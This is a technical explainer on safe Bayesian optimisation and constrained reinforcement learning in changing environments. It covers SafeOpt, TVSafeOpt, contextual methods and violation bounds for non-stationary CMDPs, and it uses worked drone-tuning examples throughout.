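$$\mu_n(x) = \mathbf{k}_n(x)^\top(\mathbf{K}_n+\lambda\mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{y}_n, \qquad \sigma_n^2(x) = k(x,x)-\mathbf{k}_n(x)^\top(\mathbf{K}_n+\lambda\mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{k}_n(x).$$

Here $\mathbf{K}_n$ contains the kernel values between all pairs of tested settings, $\mathbf{k}_n(x)$ contains those between $x$ and each tested setting, and $\lambda$ is the noise variance. The prediction is a weighted sum of past readings, and readings from nearby settings generally get more weight.

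Suppose the standard deviation is 1 everywhere before any test, the noise also has a standard deviation of 1, and the drone flies with only one set of gains.

| Distance from the tested gains | Uncertainty after 1 flight | After 100 flights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| One length scale | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Three length scales | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A hundred flights average out most of the noise at the tested gains, but they reduce uncertainty only a little at gains one length scale away and not at all at gains three length scales away. The drone can learn about those gains only by testing closer to them.

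The uncertainty $\sigma_n^2$ depends on where the drone has tested and how noisy its readings are, but not on the values of those readings, so a surprising result changes it by the same amount as an expected one. This is harmless while performance stays fixed and the kernel suits it, but becomes a problem once conditions change.

### SafeOpt, one round at a time

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, which Berkenkamp and colleagues later adapted for drones. SafeOpt chooses from a finite list of settings. It needs a starting set $S_0$ of safe settings, a kernel, and a smoothness bound $L_x$. The bound means that performance at two settings differs by at most $L_x$ times the distance between them. Let $q(x) = J(x) - J_{\min}$ be the amount by which performance $J(x)$ exceeds the safety limit $J_{\min}$, so that a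 setting is safe when $q(x) \ge 0$.

Each round begins with an interval for every setting,

$$\left[\mu(x)-\beta\sigma(x),\ \mu(x)+\beta\sigma(x)\right],$$

where a larger multiplier $\beta$ makes the algorithm more cautious. SafeOpt keeps only the part of this interval that overlaps with the intervals from all earlier rounds. The lower bound $l(x)$ can therefore only rise, and the upper bound $u(x)$ can only fall.

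The algorithm then extends the safe set. A setting $x'$ joins if some setting $x$ already in the set satisfies

$$l(x) - L_x\,d(x,x') \ge 0.$$

For example, suppose one set of gains has a lower bound of 0.5 and $L_x = 2$. Even if performance falls as steeply as the smoothness bound allows, it cannot reach the limit within a distance of $0.5/2 = 0.25$, so all gains within that distance are safe, including ones the drone has never flown with.

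SafeOpt chooses its next test from two kinds of safe setting. A maximiser might be the best setting, because its upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound in the safe set. An expander might enlarge the safe set, because at least one new setting would qualify if the expander's true value were as high as its upper bound. For example, testing a setting of the gains with an upper bound of 0.9 could certify neighbours up to 0.45 away, so that setting is an expander if any uncertified setting lies within that distance. SafeOpt tests whichever maximiser or expander has the widest interval, adds the reading to the model and starts the next round.

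A simpler rule is to test the safe setting with the highest upper bound. Sui and colleagues compared the two rules on 100 random functions, starting from 100 different safe settings on each. Both rules very rarely tested unsafe settings, but the simpler one found worse settings on average. It sometimes did not test mediocre settings at the edge of the safe set, so it never found the better ones beyond them.

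SafeOpt was also tested on recorded film ratings, with the average rating as the safety limit. For one user who liked *Return of the Jedi*, SafeOpt's first four suggestions all scored above the limit. The fourth suggestion from a standard algorithm with no safety rule, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, scored below it. Results were similar on recordings of muscle responses in rats with spinal cord injuries, where a bad choice of electrodes can be painful.

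### How wide the intervals have to be

SafeOpt is safe only if $\beta$ is large enough for the intervals to contain the true values at all settings in all rounds. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give the formula that analyses of such algorithms most often use, which Chowdhury and Gopalan published in 2017:

$$\beta = B + R\sqrt{2\left(\gamma + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)\right)}.$$

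$B$ is an upper limit on the function's RKHS norm, which measures its size and roughness relative to the kernel. If the function is a sum of kernel-shaped bumps with heights $a_i$ centred at $x_i$, its squared norm is $\sum_{i,j} a_i a_j k(x_i,x_j)$, so a single bump of height 2 has a norm of 2.

$R$ is the scale of the noise. The formula requires sub-Gaussian noise, whose tails are no heavier than those of a bell curve with standard deviation $R$.

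Here $\gamma$ (unrelated to the discount factor) is the maximum information gain, the most the agent could have learned about the function from as many readings as it has taken so far, if it had placed them as well as possible. It is larger for more flexible models, which can fit noise more easily.

$\delta$ is the allowed probability that any interval fails.

In $\beta$, $B$ accounts for uncertainty about the function, and the square-root term accounts for noise in the readings. With perfect readings, $R = 0$ and $\beta = B$, but the intervals still have width wherever $\sigma(x)$ is above zero because the function could dip between the tested settings.

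With $B = 2$, $R = 1$, $\gamma = 10$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives $\beta = 7.3$. Halving the noise $R$ reduces $\beta$ to 4.6, while making the allowed chance of failure $\delta$ fifty times smaller raises it only to 8.0, so $\beta$ is affected much more by noise than by the confidence required. With the same values, the formula in the original SafeOpt paper would make the intervals about 990 standard deviations wide on each side by round 50. A drone with intervals that wide would never leave its starting gains.

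Even $\beta = 7.3$ is higher than most people use. Berkenkamp and colleagues set $\beta = 2$ for their drone. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) report in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* that most applications fix $\beta$ at a value such as 2 or 3. They add that this often invalidates the proof, although the algorithm may still behave cautiously.

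### What SafeOpt guarantees

Sui and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every setting SafeOpt tests is safe and, after enough rounds, the setting it recommends is within $\varepsilon$ of the best one it could safely reach. Enough rounds means the first $t$ for which

$$\frac{t}{\beta_t^2\,\gamma_t} \ge \frac{C\,(N+1)}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad C = \frac{8}{\ln(1+1/\lambda)},$$

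where $N$ is the number of settings the algorithm could reach with perfect readings.

The safety half is much more useful than the half that bounds how long tuning takes. With $\beta = 7.3$, $\gamma = 10$, $N = 100$, $\lambda = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the formula gives a bound of about 2.5 million flights. In a small illustration by Berkenkamp and colleagues, their version of the algorithm found the best setting after 13 evaluations. The bound covers the worst case and is a poor guide to how long tuning takes in practice.

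SafeOpt extends its safe set through neighbouring safe settings, so it cannot reach better gains that lie beyond a band of unsafe ones. No algorithm could reach them safely with only these assumptions, because it could not establish from measurements on its own side that the far side is safe.

The probability $\delta$ covers the whole run and does not grow with the number of tests, because every test is safe if the intervals hold. This guarantee concerns the average performance of each set of gains, so a gust can still ruin a single flight.

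In return, the designer must supply a safe starting setting, a suitable kernel, and correct values for $B$, $L_x$ and the limit on the noise. The function must also stay the same throughout.

### When a certified setting becomes unsafe

SafeOpt never removes a setting from its safe set. This is sound in a fixed world, where a safe setting stays safe. But if the wind rises and the true value of the gains in the example drops from above 0.5 to −0.2, SafeOpt still lists those gains as safe, along with every neighbour it certified from them.

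Bad readings don't correct the mistake, because the algorithm keeps the old lower bound. The proof rules out the case where the new interval lies entirely below the old one, so the algorithm has no instruction for it.

The version by Berkenkamp and colleagues recalculates the safe set in every round as all settings whose current lower bound is above the limit. A setting can therefore drop out, but perhaps too late, because the model weights old and new readings equally. Suppose the drone has flown one set of gains 20 times and measured $q = 1$ each time. With the same prior and noise as in the table and $\beta = 2$, the lower bound is about 0.5. Then the wind rises and every further flight gives $q = -1$. The lower bound drops below zero only after the tenth of these flights. All ten breach the limit, while the model's uncertainty goes down.

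### TVSafeOpt

Li, Zagorowska and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel*, present an algorithm called TVSafeOpt that takes a limit on the speed of change as an input. It assumes that no setting's value changes by more than $L(t)$ between step $t$ and the next,

$$|q(x,t+1)-q(x,t)| \le L(t),$$

and it departs from SafeOpt in three places.

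The kernel covers time as well as settings, so old readings lose influence. In one of their experiments, the kernel for the safety measure was

$$\kappa\big((x,t),(x',t')\big) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2}\right)\exp\left(-\frac{(t-t')^2}{2\cdot 15^2}\right).$$

A reading from 15 steps ago is then as informative as a fresh reading one length scale away. Immediately after a single, almost noiseless reading, the uncertainty at the tested setting is 0.01. It rises to 0.07 after one step, 0.32 after five and 0.80 after fifteen. With no reading, it would be 1.

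The algorithm also extends each interval it carries over by $L(t-1)$ at both ends before taking the overlap with the new Gaussian-process interval. Without new information, lower bounds now fall and upper bounds rise.

Finally, every setting has to qualify again at every step. A setting $x'$ is in the new safe set only if some $x$ in the previous one satisfies

$$l(x) - L_x\,d(x,x') - L(t) \ge 0.$$

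If there are several safety measures, the setting must pass for each. The algorithm chooses what to test as SafeOpt does, except that it subtracts $L(t)$ in the test for expanders too.

If the same gains as before have a lower bound of 0.5, with $L_x = 2$ and $L = 0.1$ at every step, they certify neighbours within a distance of $(0.5-0.1)/2 = 0.20$, down from 0.25. If the drone takes no more readings and the Gaussian process gives no better bound, the lower bound falls by 0.1 per step.

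| Steps without a reading | Lower bound | Certified distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0 (only the setting itself) |
| 5 | 0.0 | The setting drops out |

The limit on change appears in both the widening and the rule. The extra subtraction in the rule means that a setting in the safe set now will still be safe one step later, which is useful if a test takes time.

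Drift also limits the size of the safe set in this example. Suppose each test restores a lower bound of 0.5 and readings at one setting carry no information about the others. The drone then has to return to each setting every five steps, so with one test per step it can keep only five settings certified. To keep more, it needs more frequent readings, slower change, larger margins or settings close enough that a reading at one gives information about others.

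### What TVSafeOpt guarantees

Li and colleagues prove two theorems. The safety theorem guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every setting in the safe set is safe at every step, for any pattern of change within the limits $L(t)$. The assumptions are otherwise close to those of SafeOpt. The function of settings and time must have a bounded norm under the kernel, and the starting settings must initially be strictly better than the safety limit, so that there is some margin for drift.

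The theorem about finding good settings applies only once change has stopped. It guarantees that the algorithm will, at least once within a certain number of steps, recommend a setting within $\varepsilon$ of the best in a reference region. This is slightly weaker than SafeOpt's guarantee, which holds at every step after enough rounds. The reference region also shrinks with past change. It contains the starting settings and whatever the algorithm could reach from them while keeping an extra margin of $\varepsilon + \bar L$, where $\bar L$ is an upper limit on the sum of all the $L(t)$. For example, five steps with $L(t) = 0.1$ add up to 0.5, and a setting with a true value of 0.5 then adds no neighbours to the region. The paper describes the result as reasonable for plants that sit still most of the time and move slowly to a new equilibrium. For a system that keeps changing, such as a drone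 in changing weather, the safety theorem still applies, but there is no guarantee of finding good settings.

Noise and change together cause a further problem in long runs. The multiplier $\beta$ contains $\gamma$, the most information the readings could have revealed. In a fixed world $\gamma$ grows slowly because there is less and less left to learn, but under constant change there is always something new to learn. In the extreme case where each reading concerns entirely new conditions, $\gamma$ after $n$ readings is $\frac{n}{2}\ln(1+1/\lambda)$. With a noise standard deviation of 1 and $\delta = 0.05$, the noise term in $\beta$ is then 8.8 after 100 readings and 83 after 10,000. The uncertainty $\sigma(x)$ no longer shrinks to compensate, so the intervals keep widening. The safe set would eventually become empty, and the theorem would then hold only because the set contained no settings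 that could be unsafe.

Mandl and Kekkonen (2026), in *Sharper Regret Bounds for Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandits with Constant Exploration*, show that $\beta$ need not grow if only reward matters. They prove that the standard rule of testing the setting with the highest upper bound works with a constant $\beta$, even in a world that drifts forever. Their bound on the average reward lost per round is proportional to the fourth root of the drift rate, apart from logarithmic factors, so the bound halves when the drift is sixteen times slower. The proof bounds the chance of a bad interval in each round separately, without requiring all the intervals in the run to hold at once. This is enough for reward because a few bad rounds barely lower the average. For safety, though, a small chance of failure in every round adds up over a long run, which SafeOpt's stricter condition prevents. Whether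 a constant $\beta$ could support some weaker safety guarantee seems to be an open question.

### How it did in simulation

Li and colleagues tried TVSafeOpt on an artificial problem and on a model of a gas compressor station. In both, they counted the unsafe settings that each algorithm listed as safe, whether or not it tested them, so the percentages below don't measure how often each algorithm tested an unsafe setting.

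In the artificial problem, the safe region is a disc of radius 1 that moves a distance of 1 and back every 50 steps. The starting setting becomes unsafe as the disc moves away and safe again when it returns, but SafeOpt treated it as safe throughout. Over five runs, TVSafeOpt's safe sets contained on average 99.99% fewer unsafe settings than SafeOpt's and covered 21.0% less of the truly safe region. Its dynamic regret, the reward lost compared with the best safe setting at each moment, was 66.9% lower. The method of Holzapfel and colleagues, which restarts when it detects a change, reduced the number of unsafe settings by only 84.4%, because the disc sometimes moved too smoothly to trigger the detector.

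The compressor station has three identical machines in parallel. The task is to split the flow between them to use as little power as possible while keeping the machines within their operating limits, as demand varies and the machines wear. Over ten runs, TVSafeOpt's safe sets contained 70.4% fewer unsafe settings than SafeOpt's but covered 39.3% less of the truly safe region, and its regret was 42.1% higher. Compared with the common practice of approximating the operating limits by straight lines, TVSafeOpt's safe sets contained 96.8% fewer unsafe settings, and its regret was 178.3% higher.

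So caution improved the reward in one case and reduced it in the other. Li and colleagues attribute the compressor result to the smaller safe set and to large changes in the reward between steps, which the theorem about good settings doesn't cover.

The safe sets also included some unsafe settings in both experiments, although the theorem allows this only in a share $\delta$ of runs. One likely reason is that the exact constants were not available. According to the paper, Lipschitz constants are difficult to estimate in practice, and its appendix on the experiments gives a rule that doesn't need them, which lists a setting as safe if its lower bound is at least zero. Safety then depends entirely on the Gaussian process, and so on $\beta$ and the kernel.

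These results are good evidence about change but weak evidence about noise and change together. In the artificial problem, the noise had a standard deviation of only 0.01, while the safety measure at the edge of the disc changes by up to about 0.13 per step. Averaging would be pointless with readings that accurate, because the algorithm needs little more than the latest one. With noise of 0.3, the formula for averaging under drift gives a best window of about three readings and an error of about 0.5. That error is half the largest value the safety measure ever takes, so much of the disc would be impossible to certify from a setting's own readings. A Gaussian process would do somewhat better by borrowing from neighbours, but this experiment doesn't show by how much. Small noise also hides the growth of $\beta$. With noise of 0.01, even the extreme case adds only 0.3 after 100 readings and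 3 after 10,000.

### When nothing is left in the safe set

TVSafeOpt stops if its safe set becomes empty. This can happen because no setting is safe any more or because the margins have excluded settings that are safe, and the algorithm cannot distinguish the two cases.

When the algorithm stops, the physical system keeps running. A compressor station still has customers to supply, and a drone is still in the air with some set of gains in its controller. No gains are certified any longer, including the last ones the drone used. A real system would therefore need a fallback action, such as landing under a simple controller that works in all foreseeable conditions. The theorem does not provide one, and its guarantee does not cover what the machine does after the algorithm stops.

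The sequence $L(t)$ can vary from step to step, so a designer who knows that someone will switch on a fan at step 200 can enter a large value there. But a value that exceeds every lower bound also empties the safe set at that step. An unannounced shift violates the assumption behind $L(t)$, and the algorithm continues with a safe set that may be wrong.

### When the agent can see what is changing

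An agent can often measure the cause of the change, as a drone does when it checks its battery with a voltmeter. Contextual safe optimisation adds this measurement, called the context, to the Gaussian process as another input, usually by multiplying a kernel for settings by one for contexts. Stenger and colleagues describe how the agent reads the context before each trial and calculates the safe set for that context alone. Flights at 80% charge then provide some evidence about the same gains at 75%, and the flight data become useful again when the next battery reaches the same charge.

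Time can also serve as the context, and Li and colleagues use this to derive TVSafeOpt's intervals from an earlier result on contexts. But as Stenger and colleagues point out, time only increases, and each value occurs once. The theory of contextual SafeOpt treats every context as a separate problem. It guarantees a near-optimal setting for a context only if that context comes up often enough, so it gives no such guarantee when time is the context.

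Contextual methods also need a safe starting point for every context, whereas TVSafeOpt needs one only at the beginning because it carries its safe set forward from step to step. This difference matters less if one sluggish set of gains keeps the drone in the air at every charge level, since those gains can then serve as the starting point for all levels and as a fallback action. Otherwise, someone has to find safe gains for each charge level before the algorithm can begin, which is a large part of what the algorithm was meant to do.

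In exchange, a contextual method can cope with jumps. A fresh battery raises the drone's charge from 20% to 100% in one step. TVSafeOpt would need a very large $L(t)$ to allow for that, while a contextual method moves to the safe set for a full battery. It cannot account for changes that the context leaves out, such as a bent rotor, so the drone would still need a kernel over time or some way to detect those changes.

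### Other noise, other agents and a limit on the violation rate

Few studies handle both safety and change over time. Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 studies that tuned controllers or robots on real hardware and found that most of those that went beyond the basic method added only one extension, such as safety or context. They name the quadcopter work of Holzapfel and colleagues as an exception that handles both safety and change.

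The usual proofs require light-tailed noise of the same size at every setting. Wind doesn't fit this assumption, because a few gusts are extreme and a drone with aggressive gains may be far more sensitive to gusts than one with gentle gains. In *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025) use the scenario approach to derive a high-probability limit on the noise, then prove safety and optimality with intervals built on that limit. They tested the method on artificial examples and a simulated robot arm. It doesn't address a changing world, and the limit on the noise could go out of date if the weather changed.

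*Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (2025) uses a time-varying model for a reward function that is fixed. Several agents tune their own controllers, and the shared reward depends on all of them, but each agent sees only its neighbours' settings. The reward seems to change to any one agent because agents it cannot see are adjusting their controllers. To account for this, each agent uses a Gaussian process over time and the settings it can see, and predicts one step ahead.

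A more radical option is to stop demanding that there be no violations. Avery, da Silva and Jensen (2026), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, build on a version of SafeOpt that limits the share of steps with a violation to a chosen rate, such as 5%. It does not calculate $\beta$ from assumptions about smoothness. The algorithm keeps a score that goes up after each violation and down slightly after each safe step, and sets

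$$\beta = F^{-1}\left(\frac{1+\text{score}}{2}\right),$$

where the score is kept between 0 and 1 and $F^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. At a score of 0, $\beta$ is 0 and the algorithm uses no margin at all. At 0.5 it is 0.67, at 0.95 it is 1.96, and as the score approaches 1 it grows without limit, which leaves only the settings that were safe from the start.

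This approach avoids having to guess $B$, but the algorithm learns how cautious to be from its own violations. A limit of 5% permits 50 violations in 1,000 steps, which may be acceptable if a violation is a disappointing film, but not if it is a crash. The starting settings must also remain safe, because the algorithm falls back on them when it has used up its allowed violations.

Avery and colleagues have in mind a clinical trial in which a new treatment must not do much worse than standard care. Nobody observes how a patient on the new treatment would have fared under standard care, so their method estimates that outcome from earlier patients, with an interval that allows for error. The method also corrects for changes in the mix of patients, but not for changes in how a given patient responds to treatment. After a sudden change, the algorithm pauses and reweights the earlier data to resemble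 the new patients. Under gradual drift, it gives older data less weight and uses standard care at every other step. This ensures that it always has recent results for comparison, but halves the rate of exploration.

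## Proofs that bound total violations when the world changes between episodes

SafeOpt and TVSafeOpt certify a setting before they test it. This is much harder for an agent that chooses a new action at every step, because it has so many possible policies. With only 20 states and 3 actions, there are about 3.5 billion deterministic policies. Proofs for CMDPs therefore usually allow the agent to exceed its budget at times while it learns, and they bound the total excess over many episodes. An episode is one run of the task, such as a flight or a day of medical treatment. Dynamics, rewards and costs may all differ from one episode to the next.

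### A price on harm

Most of these proofs concern primal-dual learning, which puts a price $\nu$ on cost. The agent looks for the policy that maximises

$$V_r(\pi) - \nu\,\big(V_c(\pi) - d\big),$$

and after each episode it updates the price:

$$\nu \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \nu + \eta\,(\hat V_c - d)\}.$$

Here $\hat V_c$ is the estimated cost of the policy the agent has just used, and $\eta$ sets how fast the penalty weight changes. Unlike a fixed penalty, this weight keeps rising while the estimated cost is over budget, so eventually no lap is fast enough to make up for the harm.

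Suppose a drone has two policies. The fast one earns a reward of 10 per flight and causes 3 minutes of repairs on average. The slow one earns 6 and causes none. The budget is 1 minute of repairs per flight. The fast policy is the better choice while the penalty per minute of repairs is below 4/3. If the penalty starts at zero and $\eta = 0.5$, the drone flies fast twice, which raises the penalty to 1 and then to 2. Two slow flights bring it back down to 1. The drone then keeps repeating one fast flight and two slow ones, so its repairs average exactly 1 minute per flight.

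Real algorithms adjust the policy more gradually, raising the probability of actions that look good under the current penalty and lowering the probability of the others.

### Measuring change, and the reward lost to it

In a changing world the best policy changes too, so these proofs measure lost reward by dynamic regret. Over $K$ episodes it is

$$\mathrm{DR}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[V_r^{k}(\pi_k^*) - V_r^{k}(\pi_k)\right],$$

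where $\pi_k$ is the policy the agent used in episode $k$ and $\pi_k^*$ is the best one that meets that episode's constraint.

The variation budget $B$ (unrelated to the norm limit in SafeOpt) has three parts. The part for rewards is

$$B_r = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max_{s,a}\left|r_{k+1,h}(s,a) - r_{k,h}(s,a)\right|.$$

$B_c$ does the same for costs and $B_P$ for transition probabilities, and $B$ is the sum of all three. If the cost of every step in a ten-step flight jumps by 0.5 overnight, that adds 5 to the budget. If the cost of every step instead drifts by 0.00005 per episode, that also adds about 5 over 10,000 episodes. A proof based on $B$ therefore covers both sudden shifts and drift, whereas TVSafeOpt needs a limit on the change at every step.

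Old episodes go out of date, so these algorithms either give them less weight or restart on a schedule, discarding the old data each time. Choosing how long to wait between restarts involves the same trade-off as choosing the best window for a drifting safety margin. In the best case below, the average loss per episode is proportional to $(B/K)^{1/3}$, the cube root of the average change per episode.

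### What the designer has to know

Ding and Lavaei (2023), in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, gave the first such bounds for CMDPs whose rewards, constraints and dynamics can all change. Their algorithm needs $B$, or an upper limit on it, in advance, along with a limit on how much the best policy changes from episode to episode. It also needs one of two further assumptions.

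One option requires knowing how much the constraint and the dynamics will change between each restart and the next. It also requires that some policy can meet the constraint in every episode, even if only barely. Ding and Lavaei suggest this option for problems with good forecasts, such as matching energy supply to demand.

Alternatively, the algorithm can be given a margin $\zeta$ such that, in every episode, some policy stays under budget by at least $\zeta$. The ideal penalty weight then cannot exceed $H/\zeta$, because at that weight a slack of $\zeta$ already counts as much as $H$, the largest total reward possible in an episode (rewards are at most 1 per step). The algorithm can therefore cap its penalty weight at $2H/\zeta$. Without the margin there may be no such limit, so the algorithm shrinks the weight a little at every update to keep it stable.

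Two features make the method poorly suited to a real drone. Unlike SafeOpt, it uses optimistic estimates for the constraint as well as the reward, so an action it has hardly tried looks safe. At every restart, it also returns to choosing all actions with equal probability. With 10,000 episodes and a total change of 1, the formula for small state spaces gives a restart every 464 episodes, so the drone would take off with random thrust commands 22 times, counting the first flight.

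For small state spaces and a known margin, both dynamic regret and total violation grow as $K^{2/3}$. If the local changes are known instead of the margin, the designer can trade regret against violation, from $K^{2/3}$ for regret and $K^{5/6}$ for violation to $K^{3/4}$ for both. For large state spaces that a linear model can describe, both grow as $K^{3/4}$ under either assumption. The table omits all constants.

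| Growth of total violation | Average per episode after 10,000 episodes | Episodes until the average is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| $K^{1/2}$ | 0.01 | 100 |
| $K^{2/3}$ | 0.05 | 1,000 |
| $K^{3/4}$ | 0.10 | 10,000 |
| $K^{5/6}$ | 0.22 | 1,000,000 |
| $K^{7/8}$ | 0.32 | 100,000,000 |

The constants are large, though. The bound for linear models also contains a factor of $H^{5/2}$. Even with a single feature and a total change of 1, it limits the average violation only to about $H^{5/2}K^{-1/4}$, while no episode can exceed its budget by more than $H$. The bound is therefore uninformative until $K$ passes $H^6$, which is a million episodes for a ten-step task and $10^{18}$ for a ten-second flight at 100 commands a second. These rates describe how violations grow in the long run, and I wouldn't use them to predict how a particular drone will behave.

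### Zero total violation, and an unknown variation budget

*Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs* (Wei, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) removed two of these requirements. Its algorithm for small state spaces is model-free, which means it never estimates the transition probabilities. For each step, state and action, it stores one running estimate of future reward and one for the constraint. With 1,000 states, these estimates take about a thousandth of the memory of a full transition table. The algorithm updates the weight on the constraint only at the end of each stretch.

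They also showed that the agent can bring the total violation down to zero by aiming for a stricter budget, $d - \varepsilon$. If the total excess over the stricter budget is at most $X$, the total excess over the real one is at most $X - K\varepsilon$, which is zero when $\varepsilon = X/K$. A bound of 1,000 over 10,000 episodes would need $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The drone with two policies would then aim for 0.9 minutes of repairs instead of 1, flying fast on 30% of flights instead of 33%, and its average reward would drop from 7.33 to 7.2.

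This works only if some policy can meet the stricter budget, so $K$ has to be large enough to make $\varepsilon$ small. For two states, two actions, two steps and a slack of 1, the condition in their theorem for small state spaces requires more than $10^{40}$ episodes. As with SafeOpt, the worst case is far from typical. In their grid-world simulation, the algorithm soon met its constraint despite the changes, while one method that ignored the constraint and another that ignored the changes failed to meet it.

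They also removed the need to know $B$. A second algorithm splits the run into blocks, runs the first algorithm with one guess of $B$ per block, and more often picks guesses that have scored well. A guess is scored by the reward it earns, but it gets only a small credit if its block breaks the constraint. The agent therefore learns that a guess was bad partly by breaking the constraint for a whole block, which in the linear version is 100 episodes out of 10,000.

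When $B$ is unknown, the linear version's bounds on regret and violation rise from $K^{3/4}$ to $K^{7/8}$. Ignoring constants, this raises the bound on average violation over 10,000 episodes from 0.1 to 0.32. Wei and colleagues also give a method based on convex optimisation that recovers $K^{3/4}$ without knowing $B$. Tightening the constraint can again bring the total violation to zero if $K$ is large enough.

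### When clean flights pay for crashes

"Zero total violation" sounds like a promise that nothing goes wrong, but it depends on how one adds up the violations. In terms of cost, Ding and Lavaei define the total as

$$\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(V_c^{k}(\pi_k) - d_k\right)\right]^+,$$

where $[x]^+$ means $x$ if it is positive and zero otherwise. The sum comes first, so an episode under budget cancels one over budget. Wei and colleagues use the average of the same kind of sum.

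After 10,000 flights, the drone in the pricing example has flown fast 3,334 times, each time with a policy that is 2 minutes over budget. The excess from the fast flights adds up to 6,668 minutes, but the total violation is 2 minutes because the slow flights cancel the rest.

Ding and Lavaei defend the definition by arguing that in supply chains and energy systems, it may be enough for supply and demand to balance in the long run. They add that the agent may be unable to satisfy a changing constraint in every episode because it does not know the constraint in advance. Both points seem fair for repair bills or stocks of fuel, where a saving today makes up for an excess yesterday.

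Suppose instead that the cost is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, with a budget of 1% per flight. Zero total violation over 10,000 flights then allows 100 crashes on average, and they could all come early because later flights without crashes would offset them. A total violation of 1,000 would allow 1,100 crashes. Someone testing cheap drones in a net might accept either figure, but nobody would for an aircraft with passengers.

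### Bounds that forbid offsetting

The stricter measure takes the positive part of each episode before adding:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[V_c^{k}(\pi_k) - d_k\right]^+.$$

*An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proved that this total need grow only as $\sqrt{K}$, even if the costs change arbitrarily between episodes. Ignoring constants, that is an average violation of 0.01 per episode after 10,000 episodes. The algorithm bases its penalty on a running total that counts only violations, so slack never lowers the penalty. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (Yu, Wei and Lee, 2026) reached the same rate for linear models, even when rewards also change arbitrarily. Its computing time does not depend on the number of states. Neither result requires a policy that satisfies the constraints with slack.

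Proofs that allow arbitrary change give better rates than those that assume a limited variation budget because they assume an easier problem in other ways. The transition probabilities stay fixed, so the results cover people walking into the flying area or a new speed limit, but not a draining battery. The agent also learns the whole cost function after each episode, so a drone would have to find out after every flight the cost of every manoeuvre it did not make.

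The benchmark for reward is also weaker. Both papers compare the agent with the best single policy that meets the constraint in every episode. If the flying area is full of people on one day in a hundred, that policy might be to stay on the ground, and its reward would be easy to match. A policy that meets the constraint only on average over the run would be a more demanding benchmark, but Yu and colleagues cite a 2009 result by Mannor and Tsitsiklis showing that no algorithm can keep both regret against that benchmark and total violation growing more slowly than $K$.

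A still stronger promise is to meet the constraint in every episode, with high probability. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, prove it for an agent that starts with a known safe policy. Only the rewards may change, while the dynamics and the distribution of costs stay fixed. In each episode the agent draws at random between the safe policy and a new one. Suppose the safe policy costs at most 0.5, the new one might cost as much as 3, and the limit is 1. The agent then uses the safe policy with probability

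$$\frac{3 - 1}{3 - 0.5} = 0.8,$$

which keeps the expected cost at or below $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 3 = 1$. Every episode satisfies the constraint in this sense, yet one flight in five uses a policy that might cost three times the limit. As the agent learns more about the new policy's true cost, it can use it more often if that cost turns out to be low. Their algorithm first looks for a safe policy with more slack, because a bigger margin allows more exploration.

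Some results cover cases between fixed and arbitrary costs. *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* (2024) measures change as corruption, the total distance between each episode's conditions and one fixed reference, chosen to make that total as small as possible. For an earlier algorithm, *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) cites bounds of order $\sqrt{K} + C$ without offsetting, where $C$ is the amount of change. Corruption suits brief disturbances much better than lasting ones. If a cost rises by 0.1 halfway through 10,000 episodes and stays there, the variation budget counts the change as 0.1, but the corruption is 500.

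*Safety in the Face of Adversity* (2025) guarantees zero violations when constraints change slowly, with dynamic regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. It studies online convex optimisation, where the agent picks a point each round and its choice doesn't affect the next round's state, so the problem is closer to tuning a drone's gains than to flying it. None of these results both rules out offsetting and allows the dynamics of a CMDP to change within a variation budget, and a drone with a fading battery needs both.

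### Planning for the worst change

A different approach drops the running total and prepares for the worst that could happen next. Lecarpentier and Rachelson (2019), in *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes, a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the agent knows exactly how the environment behaves now but not how it will change. Lipschitz limits bound the speed of change:

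$$W_1\big(P_t(\cdot\mid s,a),\,P_{t'}(\cdot\mid s,a)\big) \le L_P\,|t-t'|, \qquad |r_t - r_{t'}| \le L_r\,|t-t'|.$$

The Wasserstein distance $W_1$ between two distributions is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where moving probability takes work equal to the amount moved times the distance.

Their algorithm, RATS, searches a tree of possible futures as a chess program does. The agent picks its best action, then an imaginary opponent lowers the reward and moves probability towards the worst next state, as far as the limits allow. For example, suppose a manoeuvre now always takes the drone to a safe spot one metre from a wall, and $L_P$ is 0.1 metres per step. Three steps ahead, the search assigns a $0.3/1 = 30\%$ chance to the drone ending up at the wall instead.

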